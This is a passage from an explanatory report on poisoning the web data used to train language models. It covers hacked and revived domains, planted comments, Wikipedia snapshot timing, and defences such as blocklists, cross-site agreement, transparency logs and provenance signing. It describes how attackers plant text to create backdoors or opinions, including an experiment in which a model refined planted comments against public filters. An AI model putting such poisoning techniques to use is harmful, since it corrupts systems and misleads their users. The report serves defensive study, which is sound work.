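Reversal times vary widely between articles. Editors made half of the reversals within five minutes, so an average of 2.5 hours means some edits lasted much longer. An article that few people watch would get less protection than the formula suggests. The estimate also assumes that an attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore an edit after a volunteer removes it.

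The other proposal is to make the snapshot but wait before publishing it. During the wait, Wikipedia would add to the snapshot any corrections that trusted moderators made to the live articles. It would have to ignore changes from everyone else, because an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good text.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits reversed before the snapshot from 50% to 90%. Both percentages leave out vandalism that nobody ever noticed, so the share of all bad edits removed would be lower than 90%.

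Waiting seems the better method because it uses the volunteers' work, and a day's delay hardly matters to a developer. But neither method would catch a false statement that human editors consider reasonable, and both would be weaker in languages with fewer moderators.

Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before Carlini and colleagues published their study. Carlini's team sent Wikipedia its two proposed defences but does not report that Wikipedia adopted either. The 6.5% estimate applies to snapshots from 2022 and may not hold for current ones.

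### Why the same methods do not work for Common Crawl

Random order and a one-day wait both depend on people finding bad edits quickly. Wikipedia has thousands of volunteers watching for them, while the clock museum has one part-time webmaster. Common Crawl has no moderators who could review two billion pages a month, and most site owners wouldn't know a crawl was under way.

If the museum's webmaster takes three months to notice an intruder's text, then Δ is three months. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl took two weeks, so the text would be there throughout. Changing the order in which the crawler visited pages would not help, and neither would waiting another day to publish the crawl. On a revived domain, the text belongs to the current owner, who has no reason to correct it.

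A hash check needs a correct version of each page to compare against, and Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted first copy. A developer could compare a page with an earlier crawl, but legitimate changes can be frequent and large. A newspaper's home page may change every hour, and a museum may rewrite its whole site for a new exhibition. A large difference therefore does not show that someone has tampered with the page. Even among CC-3M's pictures, which their owners had less reason to edit, most of those still online had changed within five years.

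Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers might instead look for agreement between sites, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to alter many sites rather than one.

Requiring agreement between sites would make a small attack harder, but it would also remove information that only one honest source provides. If the clock museum is the only site that describes how a local clockmaker worked, no other site can confirm its page. Agreement can also be artificial, since search spammers already place similar text on large numbers of hacked sites. A developer would need to know whether the sites were independent before treating their agreement as evidence.

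Carlini and colleagues offer no general solution for Common Crawl. They write that any notion of which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best", and that a workable defence would depend on how a developer plans to use the pages.

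## Can provenance records and site checks show which pages to trust?

A developer who uses Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with, so they need other evidence to decide whether to trust it. Researchers have proposed checking the pages in a corpus, keeping better records of where pages came from, and improving security at the websites themselves. Most of the proposals for corpora remain untested. The most detailed measurements are of how long hacked websites stay hacked, and they date from 2014 and 2015.

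### Blocklists and changes of owner

The developers of Dolma 3 and Falcon RefinedWeb both used blocklists, which are lists of web addresses, or words in addresses, that mark pages to leave out of a corpus. Blocklists take little computation, since software can reject a page by its address alone, and they work well against sites that someone has already identified. TildeOpen's developers used one to exclude the Pravda network.

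Blocklists would help much less with a clock museum's hacked website. Nobody would list its domain before noticing the hack, and by then a crawler might have copied the altered pages. A list of words could catch a new page with "casino" in its address, but not a paragraph added to the existing page on winding clocks, whose address would stay the same. Listing the whole domain would also discard everything the curator wrote, including pages that Common Crawl copied years before the break-in. A list that gave the dates of each hack would avoid this, but someone would have to establish them.

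To catch lapsed domains, a developer could check whether a domain has changed owners since Common Crawl first visited it. Registration records help, because a domain gets a new creation date if it lapses completely and someone buys it again. If a 2014 crawl includes the museum's site but the domain's creation date is in 2023, the museum may no longer own it. This check would miss TUAW, because Yahoo sold that domain while its registration was still valid. It also can't detect a hacked site, because the owner hasn't changed.

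A check for changes in domain ownership would also flag many harmless new owners. Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem in their search of CC-3M by also requiring the pictures to have changed. But web pages change so often that the same test on Common Crawl would probably still flag many honest sites.

### Comparing successive crawls

Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating the page as riskier if new user comments have appeared between them. Common Crawl already stores the copies, so the comparison would mainly need computing power. It could also help with hacked sites. If a paragraph about slot machines appears on a museum's page in one crawl and is gone by the next, somebody probably put it there without the museum's consent.

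The method needs an earlier copy of the page, though. About a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl were new, and the pages that spammers add to hacked sites would usually first appear among them. A developer could wait for the next crawl to see which text disappears, but would then be training on older text. Waiting would not help with a revived domain, because the new text would stay up.

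False alarms may be the bigger problem, since legitimate pages also change and busy forums gain comments all the time. Graf and colleagues did not test the comparison, so the number of legitimate pages it would flag is unknown.

### Treating comments separately

Comments are easier to deal with, because an extraction tool can often tell them apart from the article above them. Graf and colleagues propose either removing comments before extraction or keeping them but filtering them separately, for example by quality or age. In their sample, 85.2% of pages with comments used WordPress, so a tool that recognised WordPress's usual layout would cover most of these pages. Custom comment forms would be harder to recognise.

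Removing comments would also remove useful text, such as a reader's correction to the museum's instructions. On a question-and-answer site, visitors write most of the content, so a crude rule could delete nearly all of it.

A milder option is to give less weight in training to pages that let people post without an account. This would reduce planted text but not eliminate it, which may not be enough if a few hundred documents can create some backdoors, as Souly and colleagues found. The crawled page also doesn't show whether a moderator reads each post, so a moderated guest book would lose weight along with a neglected one.

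Graf and colleagues tested neither option. Both apply only to visitors' posts, so neither would affect an intruder's changes to the article itself or a revived domain full of new articles.

### Requiring agreement between sites

Carlini and colleagues proposed trusting a caption only if it appears on many websites. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, has since recommended this to anyone who uses web-crawled data. The agencies consider judgements about which domains to trust too ad hoc to rely on, but they do not report a test of the caption check.

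The Pravda network's claims and the phone scammers' numbers would look well supported if judged only by how many sites repeat them. Carlini and colleagues compare this to the problem blockchains face of reaching agreement when some participants may be dishonest. Blockchains deal with it by making influence expensive to gain, but a new website costs a few dollars a year.

Pipelines like Olmo 3's delete repeated text, so a developer would have to count the sites that make a claim before removing duplicates. Recognizing the same claim in different words would be harder, and would probably require running a language model on an enormous number of pages.

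### What a signed record can prove

Better records also address the risk that people unknowingly receive different versions of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs modelled on certificate transparency, a system for monitoring the companies that issue web certificates by recording new certificates in logs anyone can read. If a company issues a false certificate for the museum's domain, the museum can find it in the logs and complain.

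People can add entries to such a log, but nobody can secretly change an old one. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains:

parent = H(left, right),

where "left" and "right" are the two hashes below. Changing any entry changes the final hash, so two people with the same final hash have the same log. Proving that one entry is in a log of n entries takes only about log₂ n hashes, or 33 for a list of five billion image addresses.

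Each entry in a dataset's log would contain a picture's address, caption and hash. Users could then tell if a maintainer, or someone who had broken into the maintainer's account, had given them a different list from everyone else's. Outsiders could also use the log to report wrong captions and lapsed domains. Carlini and colleagues suggest similar logs for stored collections and download software, but they only outline the idea and did not build one.

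The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that organisations digitally sign data they already hold, and that anyone who revises the data sign the revision. The organisation keeps these records in a database that people can add to but not alter, and checks the database before each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the training and audit the data. This should detect changes an employee makes to a page after it is downloaded, but not changes an intruder made on the original website before then.

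Content credentials start earlier, with the person who made a picture or other media file. They are signed details attached to the file, such as who created it and how people have edited it since. The museum could attach them to its photograph of the longcase clock, and a stranger's picture of a teapot would then lack the museum's signature. The agencies caution that credentials cannot by themselves show that content is true. A developer who insisted on them would also have to discard every page and picture without them, which is nearly everything in an archive reaching back to 2013.

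Provenance records don't show who controlled a website when the crawler arrived. Suppose an intruder breaks into a museum's site at nine in the morning and alters a page, and CCBot visits at noon. The record will correctly give the museum's address, the time of the visit and a hash of the altered page. If the museum's server signs pages automatically, the altered page may also have a valid signature.

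Such a record could still be useful later. If the museum finds the break-in and publishes the dates, a developer can look up every copy from that period and remove it before the next training run. But the museum has to notice the hack first, and many site owners take a long time to do that.

### How long do hacks last?

In *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), Li, Ho and colleagues from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, followed 760,935 break-ins that Google's systems detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Some of the sites served malicious software to visitors. The others, which are more relevant to training corpora, contained scams, search spam or cloaked pages.

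Owners cleaned up 6.6% of the sites within a day of detection, 27.9% within two weeks, 41.2% within a month and 59.5% by the end of the study. The remaining sites had been on Google's lists for a median of four months. Some of these owners had had little time to act, but a third of the break-ins that began before January 2015 were still unresolved.

The researchers counted from the day Google flagged a site, so the intruder's text had been there for longer than these figures suggest. However, the figures for the malicious-software group may also include time after a clean-up, because Google might not recheck those sites for two weeks.

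The kind of warning made a large difference:

| Type of hack and warning | Sites cleaned up by the end |
|---|---|
| Search spam and scams, warning in search results only | 43.4% |
| Search spam and scams, with a direct message to the owner | 76.8% |
| Malicious software, with browser and search warnings and an email to the domain's listed contact | 54.6% |
| Malicious software, with a direct message as well | 82.4% |

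Google sent direct messages only to owners who had registered with Search Console, its free service for people who run websites. Such owners might be more diligent anyway, so Li and colleagues looked at registered owners who had received no message. Two weeks after a spam hack, 24.5% of them had cleaned up their sites, compared with 21.0% of unregistered owners. The message therefore seems to account for most of the difference in cleanup between owners who received one and those who didn't. Among spam sites that recovered, half were clean within 7 days if the owner received a message, compared with 18 days for the rest.

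The main obstacle was reaching people. Only 22% of the spam incidents involved a site whose owner had registered beforehand.

Some hacks were much harder to remove than others. When the spam was in a single directory, about half the sites were still hacked after 27 days. When the intruder had made the site redirect visitors, only 12% recovered within 60 days. Li and colleagues suggest that cloaking may have hidden these redirects from the owners.

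Many owners also removed the spam without closing the security hole the intruder had used. Within 30 days of a clean-up, 22.3% of spam sites had been hacked again, compared with 6.0% of those that had served malicious software. Google's *Helping webmasters re-secure their sites* quotes an owner who found that "our daily and weekly backups were both infected" and eventually rebuilt the site from scratch. Experience didn't seem to help much. Among sites with several break-ins, 52.7% tended to take longer to recover each time, while 36.1% became faster.

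These figures are over ten years old, and both website software and hacking have changed since. They also cover only hacks that Google found. But they are a reason not to assume that site owners will repair a hacked page before a monthly crawl reaches it, or that a page that was clean in one crawl will be clean in the next.

### Keeping intruders out

Updating software closes many of the holes that intruders use, but owners have to know that an update is urgent. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with servers vulnerable to Heartbleed, a serious flaw discovered in 2014 in software that encrypts web traffic. Eight days after researchers emailed some of the operators, 39.5% of those emailed had fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of those who received no email.

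File-integrity monitoring software records a hash of each file it monitors on the museum's server and alerts the webmaster when one changes. It should detect a new spam page or an altered program. It would miss text that an intruder adds through WordPress, which keeps its articles in a database instead of ordinary files. It could also miss hacks like the one Elastic Security Labs investigated, which added no new page files, if the malicious add-on was outside the monitored folders.

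Somebody also has to read the alerts. In a 2012 survey of over 600 owners of hacked sites, cited by Li and colleagues, only 6% had discovered the hack through their own monitoring, while 49% learned of it when a browser warned them about their own site. Hosting companies did little better when researchers simulated break-ins on test sites at 22 of them, as only one contacted the researchers within 25 days.

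Graf and colleagues recommend that sites require accounts for commenting, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation software that flags repetitive text. Because so many sites use WordPress, changing its default settings could affect far more pages than persuading owners one at a time. The researchers did not measure how much planted text any of these measures would keep out of a corpus.

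### How Google treats revived domains

Search engines also face the problem of residual trust and have more experience dealing with it. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a rule against "expired domain abuse", which means buying a lapsed domain mainly to push low-value pages up the search rankings. Google's example is a former medical site that a new owner fills with casino material. Sites that break the rule may rank lower or not appear in the results.

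Google's rule depends on what the new owner does with the domain. It allows an old name to be used for a new, original site that serves its visitors. A bakery that buys a museum's old domain is therefore not punished, but software or a human reviewer has to judge the new owner's purpose. Checking registration dates would be easier, but it would not distinguish the bakery from a casino that bought the same domain.

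The blog The Hairpin stopped publishing in 2018. Its domain expired in 2023, and the new owner admitted buying it for its reputation. Search Engine Journal reported that Google had removed the site from its index by March 2024. Removal takes away search traffic, and with it much of the reason to revive old domains, but someone who wanted to influence a language model would not need that traffic. Removal also leaves the pages on the web, along with the old links that help Common Crawl find them.

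Google's current policies also prohibit attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. Under these policies, Google still generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. It can make exceptions after human reviewers check signs such as whether a page fits the site's design, names a responsible author or appears in nearly identical form elsewhere. Google considers none of these signs conclusive. Reviewers could apply similar tests to suspicious pages in a corpus, but only to a tiny sample of them.

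### What official guidance asks for

The May 2025 guidance from NSA, CISA and FBI is the most specific. The agencies ask the makers of web-address lists such as LAION's to publish hashes, revisit the addresses periodically, and remove or review anything that has changed. They also ask the makers to certify, as far as they can, that the dataset contained nothing malicious at publication. For web-crawled data, the agencies say they cannot yet prescribe precise filtering methods. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists.

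Few developers could follow that last piece of advice and still train a large language model from scratch. The advice makes more sense for the guidance's main audience, organisations that use AI systems in their daily operations and could choose smaller, better-documented datasets.

The agencies also suggest adding more clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that this is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor, although it may still weaken a planted opinion.

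In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) recommends hash checks to guard against hijacked domains, and provenance information for the data and models that developers obtain from others. It warns that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult", and suggests designing applications on the assumption that the model may be untrustworthy. For example, a company could limit the damage from a poisoned page, without having to find the page, by requiring a person's approval before an AI agent runs a program it has downloaded.

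The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum standard for these summaries. They must name the company's crawlers and give the collection period, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. They must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content used for training*). Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

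In its FAQ, the Commission explains the benefits mainly in terms of copyright, and the template is much less useful for tracing poison. A clock museum with a few dozen pages would almost certainly fall outside the top 10%. If a larger site were listed, an auditor could not tell from the domain name whether the company had copied a page before, during or after a hack.

### Should developers publish their sources?

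Much of what outsiders know about bad pages in corpora comes from open data. Šuppa and colleagues could find the Slovak spam farm, and Zhang and colleagues could trace a tarpit page into FineWeb, because anyone can search those collections. Nobody outside OpenAI can trace the spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary to their source pages this way.

The argument against publication is that attackers can read the same documents. Graf and colleagues point out that the makers of Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb reveal their exact sources and share their filtering tools, which an attacker could use to prepare text that passes the filters. They simulated a version of this by having a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had passed the public filters. The survival rate did not rise significantly. This was one experiment with one pipeline, and they say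 the advantage to attackers still needs study.

A published list helps an attacker most when the dataset is an index without hashes, because the list shows which domains to buy. With a snapshot, the developer already has the copies, so publishing the list after training can't help anyone change that model. It could help someone target the next version if the developer returns to the same sites.

Secrecy also offers limited protection, because Common Crawl is so widely used that an attacker can guess much of what a closed corpus contains. On present evidence, publishing a text corpus's sources after training looks better than keeping them secret. Makers of image lists should include hashes from the start.

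### Which sites would strict rules remove?

There is a reasonable case for being stricter with small sites. Li and colleagues found that intruders disproportionately hacked small, little-known sites. Fewer than 5% of the hacked sites were among the million most popular on the web. They also found that popular sites were three times as likely to recover within two weeks.

A developer could therefore avoid most such hacks by accepting only the top million domains. But this rule would exclude at least 97% of the 33.1 million domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, including those of the clock museum and nearly every other local museum, club and amateur historian. It would also still admit a good deal of spam, since a third of the domains on which Wu and colleagues found advertisements in search pages were in the top million.

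The choice is harder for languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues warn that these languages are easier to flood with planted text, which is a reason for stricter checks. But requiring several independent sources would remove most of what people have written in a language with only a few active websites. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning from an earlier audit of LAION-400M that filters applied without attention to context are "likely to censor and erase marginalized experiences".

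Šuppa and colleagues' Slovak audit suggests a more selective approach, in which a developer writes a separate rule for each fault and a native speaker checks what the rule flags. This takes more work than applying one threshold to every site, and the developer would need a speaker of each language. But a minimum reputation score might well have kept the spam farm that the audit found on Google's hosting service and removed small Slovak sites that nobody had tampered with.
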